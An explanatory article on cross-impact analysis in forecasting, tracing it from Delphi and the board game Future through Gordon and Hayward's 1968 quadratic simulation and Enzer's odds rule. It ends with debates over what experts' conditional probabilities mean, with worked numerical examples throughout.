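# Cross-impact analysis: from the 1968 matrix method to cross-impact balances

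## What is cross-impact analysis, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Cross-impact analysis is a family of forecasting methods in which experts judge, one pair at a time, how possible future developments would affect one another. A calculation then combines their judgements to estimate how likely the developments are, or to find which of them fit together. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the first version in 1966, having already written a well-known long-range forecast at the RAND Corporation. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) traces the idea to the question of whether a forecast can rest on people's perceptions of how future events may interact. French consultants later used a method of this kind to study air traffic at Paris, and Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, tried another on an imaginary crisis in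 South Asia.

### The gap in Delphi

Cross-impact analysis grew out of an older method called Delphi. In a Delphi study, a small team sends a questionnaire to a panel of experts who do not know who else is on the panel. The team then sends the experts a summary of the answers, including the reasons behind the extreme ones, so that they can reconsider. After a few rounds, the team has a list of forecasts, such as the probability that each of several dozen inventions will arrive by a given year.

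Helmer and his RAND colleague Norman Dalkey invented the Delphi procedure in the 1950s for a military problem, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook. Gordon and Helmer wrote the first published Delphi study, which appeared in 1964. *Delphi* (2016) treats anonymity and feedback as essential to any Delphi study. Both are meant to improve the answer to each question. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) defines the technique more loosely, as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem as a whole.

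But a list of separate answers describes a complex problem poorly because it doesn't show how likely developments are to occur together. Suppose a panel gives two developments a 50 percent chance each. The chance that both happen could be anything from zero, if each rules the other out, to 50 percent, if they always occur together. A planner who must prepare for both at once can't work out that chance from the list.

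Schindler reports that critics attacked Delphi because its estimates were "linearly independent", each made as if the other events on the list did not matter. That is a little unfair to the experts, since someone estimating the chance of a ban on cars in city centres is presumably thinking about air pollution and public transport too. Schindler thinks people do take such connections into account, but incompletely and unsystematically. A Delphi questionnaire has no place to write them down, so nobody can check them or work out what follows from them.

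The difficulty gets worse when a team tries to combine its separate forecasts into one coherent story about the future. *Scenario construction via Delphi and cross-impact analysis* presents the technique as a 1960s response to that task. Cross-impact analysis supplemented Delphi more than it replaced it. In the subtitle of *Delphi and Cross-Impact Techniques* (1970), Selwyn Enzer called the pair "an effective combination", and many later studies used a Delphi panel to supply the events and the estimates.

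### A card game about the future

Gordon and Helmer first put interaction between events into a board game, *Future*, which they designed for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Corporation. Kaiser made many thousands of copies and gave them away as promotional gifts. The Computer History Museum's record of *Future, a game of strategy, influence and chance* lists a third designer, Hans Goldschmidt, and box contents that include sixty event cards, ten lettered news cards and a twenty-sided die. The game was never on general sale. The game designer Sid Sackson (1966) wrote in his diary on 22 October that the day's *New York Times* had an article about it and that the public would not be able to get it.

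Each card described one event that might happen by 1986 and gave its probability, which Gordon and Helmer had set largely by judgement. The Board Game Directory's entry for *Future* mentions an 80 percent chance of lasers in medical use, an 80 percent chance of a military base in space, and a 60 percent chance that most city centres would bar private cars.

Players rolled the die to settle whether an event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to read its effects on other events. In an example Gordon gives, the probability of event 12 goes up by 10 percent and that of event 53 goes down by 15 percent, with a brief reason for each change. The players kept track of the changing probabilities and went on to the next card. An event that was unlikely at the start could become likely by the time its turn came, because of earlier events in the game.

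At the end, the cards were in two stacks, one of events that had happened and one of events that had not. Together they described one possible 1986, which depended on chance, the printed probabilities, and the effects on the backs of the cards.

Players could also "invest" in an event they wanted, as a government or a company might pay for research and development. Gordon suggests that the best move might be to invest in a secondary event that would make the one the player cared about more likely. A player who saw this had understood the main idea of cross-impact analysis, and had also discovered that it could be used not only for prediction but also to find where a policy would have the most effect.

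A single game, though, was of very little use as a forecast. It produced one of an enormous number of possible futures, and a second game with the same cards would produce another.

### Events, probabilities and the matrix

The analytical method keeps the elements of the game and names them. An *event* is a development that either happens or does not happen by a stated date. Careless wording can spoil a study, because two experts who read an event differently are estimating different things. Schindler collects several rules from earlier researchers. An event should be specific enough that people can later establish whether it occurred, so "costs will increase more than 20% in real terms" is acceptable and "costs will increase significantly" is not. It should be a single development. It should not normally have the form "A occurs because of B", because the experts will judge the link between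 A and B separately.

The *initial probability* of an event is the probability an expert gives it before any calculation. A *conditional probability* is the probability the expert gives it if some other event occurs. The difference between the two reflects a *cross-impact*, the effect that one development has on another in the expert's judgement. A *cross-impact matrix* is a table of all these pairwise judgements, with the sources of influence in the rows and the targets in the columns.

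Gordon illustrates this with an invented study of the chemical industry up to the year 2000. Three of its five events are enough to show how a matrix works:

- Intervention: the government intervenes more in innovation, in response to demands for consumer protection and pollution control.
- Computing: chemists do much of their research by calculation instead of experiment.
- Poor returns: chemical companies get a declining return on conventional research.

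| If this event occurs | Its initial probability | Intervention becomes | Computing becomes | Poor returns become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 0.20 | – | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Computing | 0.25 | 0.20 | – | 0.05 |
| Poor returns | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | – |

The top row contains the judgement that government intervention would double the probability of poor returns, from 0.20 to 0.40, and make computing somewhat more likely. Computing has no impact on the probability of intervention, which stays at 0.20.

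Each pair needs two questions, one in each direction, and the answers can differ a great deal. Computing makes poor returns much less likely (0.05 instead of 0.20), while poor returns make computing twice as likely (0.50 instead of 0.25). Presumably, companies that get poor returns from their laboratories have a motive to try computers, and computers, once they work, improve the return on research. Forecasters later argued for years about whether such answers are conditional probabilities in the strict mathematical sense.

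A *scenario* is a set of outcomes, one for each event in the study. "Intervention occurs, poor returns occur, computing does not" is a scenario, and it corresponds to the two stacks of cards at the end of the game. Three events allow eight scenarios.

### Why the matrix needs a calculation

Even this small table is hard to think through. Intervention directly makes poor returns on research more likely, but it also makes computing more likely, and computing makes poor returns less likely. The table doesn't show the net effect. Dalkey, whom Schindler quotes, remarked of larger matrices that "the task of thinking through the implications rapidly gets out of hand."

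The number of pairs and scenarios supports Dalkey's point. With n events there are n² − n ordered pairs, because each event can affect every other event but not itself. Each event has two outcomes, so there are 2ⁿ scenarios. Gordon says a study usually includes 10 to 40 events.

| Events | Pairs to judge | Possible scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1,560 | about 1.1 trillion |
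| 60 (the cards in *Future*) | 3,540 | about 1.15 billion billion |

A patient panel can make ninety judgements in a long afternoon. With 1,560, Gordon warns, "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high," but people can still do it. No panel could go through a trillion scenarios one by one. The method is practical because experts answer only as many questions as they can manage, and a computer handles the combinations.

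Judgements about pairs of events do not determine how likely the scenarios are, even when the judgements are perfect. Suppose three events each have an initial probability of 0.5, and no event changes the probability of any other, so that every entry in the matrix is also 0.5. If the events are fully independent, the probability that all three occur is one in eight. But the same matrix also fits a case with four equally likely futures, where nothing happens in one and a different pair of events occurs in each of the other three. Each event still has a probability of 0.5, both initially and given that any one of the others has occurred, but the three never all occur together.

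Asking experts about triples would settle this case, but ten events would require 360 further judgements about what two events jointly do to a third, and larger groups would require still more. Gordon acknowledges that such higher-order effects matter in the real world and that collecting judgements about them would be a tremendous labour. So practically everyone asks only about pairs. Every version of cross-impact analysis therefore has to add a rule for getting from the pairs to a picture of the whole, and different rules can give different pictures from the same experts' judgements.

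Gordon and a colleague, H. Hayward, provided the first such rule in 1968, when they programmed the game at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each *run*, the computer takes the events in random order, decides each one by chance, and adjusts the probabilities of those still undecided. After many runs, an event's revised probability is the share of runs in which it occurred.

Gordon applies a later version of this procedure to the full five-event chemical example, with intervention made certain. The probability of poor returns rises from 0.20 to 0.29, well short of the 0.40 in the matrix. Most of the gap seems to come from the random order in which the computer settles events. In about half the runs, it settles poor returns before it reaches intervention, so intervention can't affect the result. That would put the probability near 0.30, halfway between 0.20 and 0.40, and the other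 three probabilities in the same test also end up within 0.01 of their halfway points. Random ordering may be reasonable, since a real intervention might also come too late to matter, but the 0.29 depends on that rule as much as on the experts' estimates.

Cross-impact balances (CIB), a method that dates from 2001 and reached an international journal in 2006, does not use probabilities. Experts judge how strongly one development promotes or hinders another, and the calculation searches for combinations in which every element has the support of the others. For the chemical industry, an analyst would ask whether a future with intervention, poor returns and no computing is consistent, given how each of the three affects the other two, rather than how probable poor returns are. The result is a set of consistent scenarios instead of the revised probability for each event that the 1968 method produces.

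## How did Gordon and Hayward's 1968 method work, and what did their experiments show?

Gordon and Hayward assumed that most events are connected in some way, and that a person who knows the field can put numbers on the connections. They described each connection by three properties. The *mode* is whether one event enhances another (makes it more likely) or inhibits it (makes it less likely). The *strength* is the size of the impact. The *time lag* is how long the impact takes to occur.

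In an invented example, two developments might happen in the next twenty years: a cheap way of boring tunnels and a fast underground train between cities. Cheap tunnelling strongly enhances the train. Timing also matters, because a railway takes years to plan and dig. An invention in year 5 could help a great deal, but one in year 19 would come too late to do much.

Strength is a crude measure because the estimator has to combine different kinds of influence in one number. Schindler notes that Gordon elsewhere divided a connection into at least two elements, which he called feasibility and pursuit. For example, cheap tunnelling makes the train easier to build, while a fuel shortage might make more governments want to build it.

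### The formula

Let P be the probability of the train before anyone knows whether the tunnelling will arrive, and P′ its probability once the tunnelling has arrived. Gordon and Hayward assumed that the two are related by a quadratic equation:

P′ = aP² + bP + c

They then fixed what should happen at the two ends of the scale. An impossible event should stay impossible, so P = 0 must give P′ = 0, which makes c zero. A certain event should stay certain, so P = 1 must give P′ = 1. That makes a + b equal to 1, so b is 1 − a, and the equation becomes

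P′ = aP² + (1 − a)P

Only a is left to choose, and it contains all three judgements about the impact:

a = kS(t − tₘ)/t

- k is the mode. It is −1 if the impact is enhancing and +1 if it is inhibiting.
- S is the strength, a number from 0 to 1.
- t is the number of years from now to the date for which the study estimates probabilities.
- tₘ is the number of years from now until the event that has the impact occurs (the tunnelling, in this case).

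The fraction (t − tₘ)/t is the share of the period that remains when the tunnelling arrives. If it arrives today, the fraction is 1 and the impact has full strength. If it arrives on the last day, the fraction is 0, so a is 0 and P′ equals P.

The sign of k is easy to get wrong. Subtracting P from both sides of the equation gives

P′ − P = −aP(1 − P)

Since P(1 − P) is never negative, the probability rises only when *a* is negative. Schindler's thesis reverses the signs, making *a* negative for inhibiting impacts and positive for enhancing ones. A model programmed with the formula and signs as printed would therefore lower the probability when an impact is meant to raise it.

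Suppose the train has an initial probability of 0.20, the strength of the impact is 0.8, the study looks 20 years ahead, and cheap tunnelling arrives in year 5. Three quarters of the period remains, so a = −0.8 × 15/20 = −0.6. The new probability is

P′ = −0.6 × 0.20² + 1.6 × 0.20 = −0.024 + 0.32 = 0.296

The same invention in year 15 would raise the train's probability only to 0.232. An inhibiting event of the same strength in year 5 would lower it to 0.104.

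Although Gordon and Hayward list time lag among the properties of an impact, the formula has no separate term for delay. It uses only the date of the first event. An invention that works within months and one that needs a decade to spread get the same value of a if they arrive in the same year and have the same strength. To distinguish them, an estimator would have to give the slower one a lower S.

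Accounts also differ on the scale Gordon and Hayward used to record the impacts. Schindler, citing their 1968 paper page by page, gives a range of −1.0 to +1.0. Gordon, writing a quarter of a century later, gives −10 to +10. The formula only works with a strength between 0 and 1. With S = 8 instead of 0.8, the train's probability would be 1.16, and a probability can't exceed 1. So if the entries did run to 10, the program must have divided them by ten, and the choice of scale would not affect the results.

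### The simulation

The formula handles one impact at a time. To combine many of them, Gordon and Hayward had the computer play through the whole list of events, much as a player of *Future* would have done with the cards:

1. The program picks an undecided event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is lower than the event's current probability, the event occurs.
3. If the event occurs, the program uses the quadratic to adjust the probability of every event still undecided. If it does not occur, the program leaves the other probabilities alone.
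4. The program repeats these steps until it has decided every event, which completes one run.
5. It goes back to the initial probabilities and starts again, for about a thousand runs in all.

The order in which the program decided events was only partly random. While filling in the matrix, Gordon and Hayward noticed that some events would naturally come before others, so they added a second digit to each entry. The digit was 0 if the order did not matter, 1 if the first event was a likely predecessor of the second, and 2 if it was a necessary predecessor. The program decided necessary predecessors first.

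That digit can matter as much as the judgement of strength. Suppose cheap tunnelling has an initial probability of 0.50 and the train has no impact on it. If the program always decides the tunnelling first, the train has a probability of 0.296 in half the runs and 0.20 in the other half, an average of 0.248. If the order is random, the tunnelling is decided too late to affect the train in half the runs, and the average falls to 0.224. The digit doubles the train's gain from 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points, with every other judgement unchanged.

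### The missile and the trains

Gordon and Hayward tried their method on a past decision and on the future of transport. The decision was to deploy Minuteman, an American nuclear missile that had entered service in 1962. The transport events included new technology and changes in social attitudes. Gordon and Hayward drew their events from the literature, interviews with experts and their own opinions, but they made all the estimates of probability and impact themselves.

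Hindsight makes the Minuteman experiment a much weaker test. A historical case lets researchers check a forecasting method against a known outcome, but Gordon and Hayward knew the outcome too. By 1968 the missiles had been in their silos for years, and it is very hard to estimate how likely a development looked in the 1950s, or how strongly it would affect another, without being influenced by what happened. A fair test would have needed estimates from people who did not know the outcome, or estimates recorded at the time. The experiment could show only that the procedure ran and gave results that its inventors found sensible.

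Gordon and Hayward showed four ways of using the results. One was to rank the events by their revised probabilities and read the list as a possible sequence of events. They found the list in their example plausible, but realised it was no more consistent than other scenarios they could have taken from the same matrix.

They were right to be cautious, because a combination of events can be unlikely even when each event is likely. The program could also record each run as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per event, which shows which events occurred together. But twenty events have more than a million possible combinations, and a thousand runs can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

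Gordon and Hayward also ranked the events by how far their probabilities had shifted. They took the event with the largest shift to be the one "most influenced by the external events" on the rest of the list, then tried to trace the reasons for the shifts through the matrix. Among the future modes of transport, fast underground trains rose most in probability, which suggested to them that changing customer preferences, social customs and technical innovations might favour such trains.

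Schindler called this explanation an elaborate way of restating the shift. His criticism seems fair. The trains gained because Gordon and Hayward had entered impacts that favoured them, so the explanation rests on their own estimates. The computer added up many small influences that would be hard to add up by eye, which is useful but is not independent evidence that the trains were coming. The event with the largest gain may also remain unlikely. An event that rises from 10 to 18 percent gains more than one that rises from 80 to 85 percent, but it will still probably not happen.

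### Testing a policy

The method's most practical use was testing policies. Gordon and Hayward treated a policy as a decision to spend resources on making certain events more likely. They raised the initial probabilities of those events, ran the program again, and compared the results with those of the original matrix.

In the tunnelling and train example, suppose a research programme raises the chance of cheap tunnelling from 0.50 to 0.80. If the computer program decides the tunnelling first, the train's revised probability rises from 0.248 to 0.277, so a 30-point increase for one event adds about 3 points to the other. In a matrix with dozens of events, the same comparison can reveal unexpected gains, as well as lower probabilities for events that the planner wanted.

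Gordon and Hayward chose the size of the increase arbitrarily, though, and the matrix contains nothing about costs. Raising the chance of cheap tunnelling by 30 percentage points might take a large research budget or one change in safety rules. The test can show where an increase of a given size would have the most effect, but not whether anyone could afford to bring it about.

This way of testing policies has lasted much better than the quadratic. *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016) describes it in Gordon's later version of the method. Analysts first make a "calibration run" without the new policy. They then change the initial probabilities or add the policy to the matrix as a new event, and attribute the difference between the two results to the policy. Gordon adds that analysts can change an impact to represent a policy that alters an event's consequences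 but not its probability. For instance, a law that reserved new tunnels for freight would weaken the impact of cheap tunnelling on the passenger train without changing the probability of cheap tunnelling.

### Objections to the quadratic

Gordon and Hayward chose a quadratic for their formula because it was convenient and had intuitive appeal, and they suggested that others try different forms. They also saw little justification for letting mode, strength and time lag act linearly, so that twice the remaining time always gives twice the effect on a. They thought a logistic function, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, would be more suitable. They recommended that future studies get the estimates from a group, using a technique such as Delphi, instead of from the experimenters.

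Selwyn Enzer took up the last suggestion in his 1970 paper, *Delphi and Cross-Impact Techniques*, which kept the quadratic formula but took its events and estimates from a Delphi panel. The paper also raised the most damaging objection to the formula, which is that the change it produces in a probability P is proportional to P(1 − P). This is largest when P is 0.5 and approaches zero as P approaches 0 or 1. A single event therefore cannot make a very unlikely event much more likely, or a very likely one much less likely.

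Enzer compared this with a rule that multiplies an event's odds, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An event with a probability of 20 percent has odds of 0.25. Multiplying them by 20 gives odds of 5, or a probability of 83 percent. With the quadratic, the strongest possible impact, with S = 1 and no delay at all, raises the same event to 36 percent. The same arithmetic gives the following limits for other events:

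| Initial probability | Highest value after one impact, with the quadratic | Value after multiplying the odds by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The highest value in the middle column is always 2P − P², which is less than 2P, so no single impact can double an event's probability. This is a severe restriction, because forecasters often want to know about breakthroughs that make an unlikely event likely. If a fast underground train has a 5 percent chance mainly because tunnels cost too much, very cheap tunnels should raise that chance above 10 percent.

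Ordinary judgements easily exceed this limit. Two entries in Gordon's matrix for the chemical industry double a probability, from 0.20 to 0.40 and from 0.25 to 0.50, but the quadratic can raise these probabilities to at most 0.36 and 0.44.

There seems to be no reason, apart from convenience, to accept the quadratic's limits. Enzer acknowledged that the formula kept probabilities between 0 and 1, which a cruder rule of adding and subtracting percentage points could not do, but multiplying the odds does this too. It also leaves impossible events impossible and certain events certain, so it meets both of the conditions from which Gordon and Hayward derived their formula. Several impacts can still add up under the quadratic. Three full-strength impacts in a row would take an event from 20 percent to 36, then 59, and then 83.

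The restriction also undermines the ranking by shifts. A full-strength impact can add 25 points to an event that starts at 50 percent, but fewer than 5 points to one that starts at 5 percent. Events with initial probabilities near 50 percent will therefore tend to show the largest shifts, even if the estimators thought other events were just as open to influence. The underground trains may have gained the most partly because of their initial probability.

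Another problem is that the quadratic's result depends on the order of the impacts. Suppose an event with a probability of 0.20 receives one full-strength enhancing impact and one full-strength inhibiting impact. If the enhancing impact comes first, the probability rises to 0.36 and then falls to 0.13. If the inhibiting impact comes first, it falls to 0.04 and then rises to 0.08. Order sometimes matters in reality, but this difference comes from the algebra rather than the experts' judgments. Multiplying the odds instead gives the same result in either order.

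Enzer (1971), in *Cross-Impact Techniques in Technology Assessment*, abandoned the quadratic and multiplied the odds instead. Later versions of Gordon's method do the same.

### When an event fails to happen

Gordon and Hayward also admitted that their program was oversimplified because it left the other events' probabilities unchanged when an event did not occur. They thought later users could easily correct this. Whether it needs correcting depends on what the initial probabilities mean.

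According to Gordon, the first studies asked for the probability of each event assuming that none of the others had occurred. If the estimators did this, the rule makes sense. The train's 20 percent is already its chance without cheap tunnelling, so it shouldn't change if cheap tunnelling fails to arrive. But this is an unnatural way to think about the future, because someone estimating the chance of a fast underground train will probably have some idea of how tunnelling is likely to develop, and will allow for it.

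In that case the program counts the tunnelling twice. If the 20 percent already allows for an even chance of cheap tunnelling, and the train's chance with the tunnelling is 29.6 percent, then its chance without the tunnelling must be 10.4 percent for the two to average 20. The program uses 20 percent instead of 10.4, so the revised probability rises to 24.8 percent without any new information. Enzer pointed out that the method never removes the impacts that estimators have already included. The probabilities of events with many enhancing impacts will therefore tend to rise in every study, which could explain some of the increase that Gordon and Hayward found for underground trains. Enzer also conceded that people may find it hard to estimate the effect of something *not* happening.

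The rule has an especially strange result when one event must happen before another can. As Schindler describes the program, marking the first event as a necessary predecessor affected only the order in which the program decided the two events. If the predecessor did not occur, the later event kept its old probability and could still occur. The program could therefore produce a future in which the train ran through tunnels that, according to the matrix, could not have been built.

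Oxenfeldt (1973), in *Futurism*, a survey of forecasting written at Columbia University for the US Office of Naval Research, questioned the more basic assumption that two developments interact in the same way whatever else has happened. Running a cross-impact matrix on a computer requires accepting this assumption, which Oxenfeldt called "a highly dubious position." His own illustration of four developments that might arrive by 1990 shows why. They include reliable weather forecasts a month ahead, limited control of the weather, and the elimination of crop damage from weather. Both the forecasts and the weather control make it easier to eliminate crop damage, but farmers who can already prevent a hailstorm have much less use for a warning of one. The matrix has only one entry for the impact of forecasts on crop damage, and the program uses that entry whether or not anyone can control the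 weather.

Changing the formula would not fix this, because the missing information is about three events at once. Oxenfeldt still saw some value in the matrix, mainly because forecasters have to say which developments they think matter and how they are connected when they fill it in. They get this benefit even if they never run the simulation.

### How many runs are enough?

A simulation that relies on chance also gives slightly different results each time. Gordon and Hayward used a thousand runs to keep this variation small, but Schindler mentions demonstrations that seemed to work with as few as twenty. Using standard statistical methods, a researcher named Johnson found that the average probabilities settled within about fifty runs and that further runs reduced the random variation only slightly. Adding events to the matrix did not notably change the variation, so larger studies did not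 need more runs.

The finding about larger matrices is what one would expect. The random error in an event's revised probability depends on that probability and on the number of runs, and the number of other events doesn't come into it. The finding that fifty runs are enough is more doubtful. For an event that occurs in half of all runs, ordinary sampling theory gives these margins, within which about 95 percent of results should fall:

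| Runs | Margin around 50 percent |
|---|---|
| 20 | ± 22 points |
| 50 | ± 14 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1 point |

Fifty runs can separate likely events from unlikely ones, but they are far too few to test most policies. In the tunnelling example, the research programme raised the train's probability by about 3 points, but comparing fifty runs with the programme to fifty without it would often show a fall instead. Even with a thousand runs for each case, the typical random error in the difference is about 2 points. Making the gain twice its typical error would take nearly 1,900 runs for each case. Running that many was expensive in 1968, but a laptop can now do it in well under a second.

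Johnson's other conclusion, which has held up better, was that a shift in probability can be statistically significant, meaning too large to be an accident of the random numbers, without being significant for policy. With enough runs, even a shift of a tenth of a point will pass a statistical test, but it would not justify changing a government's transport plans.

More runs also don't correct errors in the estimates. If the person judging the strength of the tunnelling's effect had said 0.6 instead of 0.8, the train's revised probability would be 0.236 instead of 0.248. If the person judging the train had started from 25 percent instead of 20, the revised probability would be 0.306. Few people could say confidently which starting figure was right, yet the choice between them changes the result twice as much as the whole research programme did.

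## What does an expert mean by "the probability of B if A occurs"?

An expert who gives a fast underground train a 20 percent chance may or may not have allowed for cheap tunnelling, and the number doesn't show which. Giving the train a 30 percent chance if cheap tunnelling arrives could mean that the tunnelling would help to get the train built, or only that the two tend to occur in the same futures. Forecasters in the 1970s disagreed on both points. The same numbers can lead to quite different forecasts, depending on what the experts meant.

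### Are the other events already counted?

Experts can judge each event with the whole list in mind, allowing for the likelihood of everything on it. Gordon calls this approach more elegant than that of the first studies, in which experts judged each event as if none of the others had occurred.

Gordon demonstrates his arithmetic on a matrix of four unnamed events, and two of them show how much the choice matters. Event 1 has an initial probability of 0.25 and event 2 has one of 0.40. If event 2 occurs, the probability of event 1 becomes 0.60. Suppose the expert who gave the 0.25 was assuming that event 2 would not happen. The overall probability of event 1 is then an average of its chances with and without event 2:

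0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.39

Now suppose the expert had already allowed for event 2 when estimating the probability of event 1. The overall probability of event 1 is then 0.25, and the probability that both events occur is 0.24. Without event 2, event 1 has only about a 2 percent chance. So event 2 might help event 1 or be almost a precondition for it, and the matrix doesn't show which.

If the expert allowed for event 2 but the program assumes the expert did not, the program counts event 2 twice and raises the forecast from 25 to 39 percent. Enzer objected to this double counting.

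Asking experts to leave the other events out prevents this only if they can do it. If the list has forty events, they must imagine a world in which the other thirty-nine don't happen, even though some are nearly certain, and nobody has much intuition about such a world. Enzer asked an easier question, how probable an event is in an environment that might develop from present circumstances. But Schindler reports that Enzer also told respondents to assume no deliberate effort to change the course of events. An expert who forecasts new railways because a fuel shortage would lead governments to build them then has to ignore the main reason for the forecast.

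Allowing for the other events is more natural, but it changes the purpose of running the program. Gordon notes that if the initial probabilities already include the cross-impacts, the run may produce figures quite similar to the experts' own. Analysts then use the matrix to check whether the judgements are consistent and to work out what a policy or an unexpected event would change. The shifts that he and Hayward ranked and tried to explain in 1968 would mostly be signs that the estimates disagreed with one another, rather than discoveries about the future.

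### Limits on the answer

Estimates are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. When the initial probabilities take the other events into account, and the answers in the matrix are ordinary conditional probabilities, experts have less freedom to choose coherent estimates than they might expect.

Gordon's example has two events, n with a probability of 0.50 and m with a probability of 0.60. Write P(n|m) for the probability of n given that m occurs. The law of total probability splits the chance of n into the futures with m and the futures without it:

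P(n) = P(m) × P(n|m) + P(not m) × P(n|not m)

Solving for the figure the expert has to supply gives

P(n|m) = [P(n) − P(not m) × P(n|not m)] / P(m)

The only unknown on the right is P(n|not m), which must be between 0 and 1. If it is 0, P(n|m) has its highest possible value, 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. If it is 1, P(n|m) has its lowest, (0.50 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.17. The general rule is

[P(n) + P(m) − 1] / P(m) ≤ P(n|m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

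with the limits cut off at 0 and 1 where the formula goes past them. (When Gordon first prints the lower limit, the inequality sign is the wrong way round, but it is right when he combines the two.)

For example, if event n occurs in 50 of a hundred imagined futures and event m in 60, at least 10 futures must contain both, because 50 and 60 add up to 110. An expert who gives these probabilities but says that n can't happen if m does has therefore made a mistake. It could be in the conditional probability or in either of the initial ones, and Gordon thinks only the participants can decide which to change. He regards this rethinking as one of the main benefits of the exercise.

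Enzer had a computer make the correction. Suppose an expert puts P(n|m) at 0.95 in Gordon's example. Then P(n|not m) would have to be −0.175, which is impossible. Enzer's program would raise it to 0, the nearest possible value, and recalculate P(n|m) as 0.83. According to Schindler, this rule assumes that respondents have the right intention but the wrong number. The rule is convenient, but it always treats the conditional probability as the mistake. Perhaps the expert was right that m would make n almost certain, and should have given n an initial probability of at least 0.57.

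The limits are tight for some pairs of events and useless for others:

| Probability of n | Probability of m | Lowest probability of n if m occurs | Highest probability of n if m occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The row with 0.05 and 0.50 bears on the complaint that, under the 1968 formula, cheap tunnelling could not raise a train's chance from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. If cheap tunnelling has a 50 percent chance, and the 5 percent already allows for it, then 10 percent is the most that any coherent expert can give. A breakthrough can greatly raise the chance of an unlikely event only if the breakthrough is unlikely too. When both events have a 5 percent chance, as in the last row, any answer is within the limits, so checking answers against the limits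 can't catch a mistake.

### Asking the question in both directions

A much stricter rule applies when experts judge the same pair both ways round. A future that contains m and n is the same future whichever event one mentions first, so

P(m) × P(n|m) = P(n) × P(m|n)

Suppose an expert puts P(n|m) at 0.70 in Gordon's example. Both events then occur in 42 percent of futures (0.60 × 0.70). Event n occurs in 50 percent of futures, so P(m|n) must be 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. The limits alone would have allowed P(m|n) to be anything from 0.20 to 1.

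Dividing both sides of the rule by P(m) × P(n) shows that each event must multiply the other's probability by the same factor, which is 1.4 here (0.50 becomes 0.70, and 0.60 becomes 0.84). If m makes n more likely, n must also make m more likely, so impacts can't be one-way or go in opposite directions.

The symmetry also means that once the experts have given the initial probabilities, half of the matrix follows from the other half. Schindler credits this point to *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976). A ten-event study therefore needs 45 conditional probabilities instead of 90. The other 45 can serve as a check but add no information. Practically everyone who filled in a matrix thought that the probability of B given A and the probability of A given B were separate questions, so they must have had something other than an ordinary conditional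 probability in mind.

Gordon's examples support this. All twelve entries in his four-event matrix are within the limits, yet none of the six pairs satisfies the symmetry rule. Event 1 has a 25 percent chance and raises event 2 to 50 percent, so both would occur in 12.5 percent of futures. But event 2 has a 40 percent chance and raises event 1 to 60 percent, so both would occur in 24 percent. If a program takes just these two events in random order and adjusts for both occurrence and non-occurrence, both occur in about 18 percent of runs, halfway between the two figures. Each event also keeps its initial probability, so the output doesn't reveal the inconsistency.

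The chemical-industry matrix breaks the rule more severely. The impacts between computing and poor returns go in opposite directions, with one lowering a probability from 0.20 to 0.05 and the other raising a probability from 0.25 to 0.50. Both pairs that involve government intervention also break the rule.

Estimates can obey both rules for every pair of events and still be inconsistent. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.50, and no two can occur together. Every conditional probability is then 0, which is within the limits and symmetrical. But if each event occurred in 50 out of 100 possible futures, with no overlap, the three would take up 150 futures. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes a more recent method that deals with this by treating each of an expert's statements as a constraint on the probabilities of all the scenarios at once.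 The method also helps the expert keep the statements coherent while giving them.

Jackson and Lawton concluded that such difficulties with probabilities ruled out cross-impact analysis as a quantitative technique in its existing form, although it could still promote discussion and some of its results could serve as a rough guide. They also calculated bounds on the chance that several events would all occur, or all fail to occur, and suggested using these instead of the simulation. For three events, each with a 50 percent chance and no impact on the others, the chance that all three occur could be anything from 0 to 25 percent. A range is less satisfying than the single figure a simulation gives after a thousand runs, but the judgements don't justify anything more precise.

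### If the expert means a cause

An expert could reasonably give the answers in the computing example, even though they break the symmetry rule. They seem contradictory only when read as ordinary conditional probabilities. Read as claims about causes, they describe two different sequences of events, one that starts with computers and one that starts with poor returns.

Even the usual wording of the question encourages the causal reading. Gordon asks, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" The word "new" suggests that m has happened and changed something. Schindler also lists the instructions that usually went with the question: each event happens at most once, no event has to happen, and no two happen at the same moment. The last instruction is useful only if the order of events matters.

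Some forecasters saw the difficulty early. *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (Amara, 1972) offered a calculus for "sequence-dependent events". In the same year Murray Turoff, later a co-editor of *The Delphi Method*, argued that the entries of a matrix did not have to obey the usual laws of probability. According to Schindler, Turoff based this on a small example with two events fixed in time. The reasoning can be reconstructed with a vote on a new railway in 1980 and the opening of the line in 1985. The opening can't affect the vote, so someone thinking about causes would leave the vote's probability unchanged. But someone who learns that the line has opened can be almost sure that the vote passed.

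Turoff concluded that an analyst should assume each respondent's answers are consistent with one another, and he based his own formula on that assumption. Respondents could see the results of their answers on a computer and revise the answers until the results matched their expectations.

Two Australian researchers, Mitchell and Tydeman, agreed with Turoff about what respondents meant but drew a different conclusion. They replied that his example showed only that the questions were about events in a certain order. If people answer as though one event comes first, they argued, the question should state that order, and the laws of probability then apply to the ordered events like any others. Schindler added that hardly anyone can produce a complete set of compatible judgements about a complex problem on demand, and that an analyst who gives up the laws of probability has little basis for choosing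 one calculation over another.

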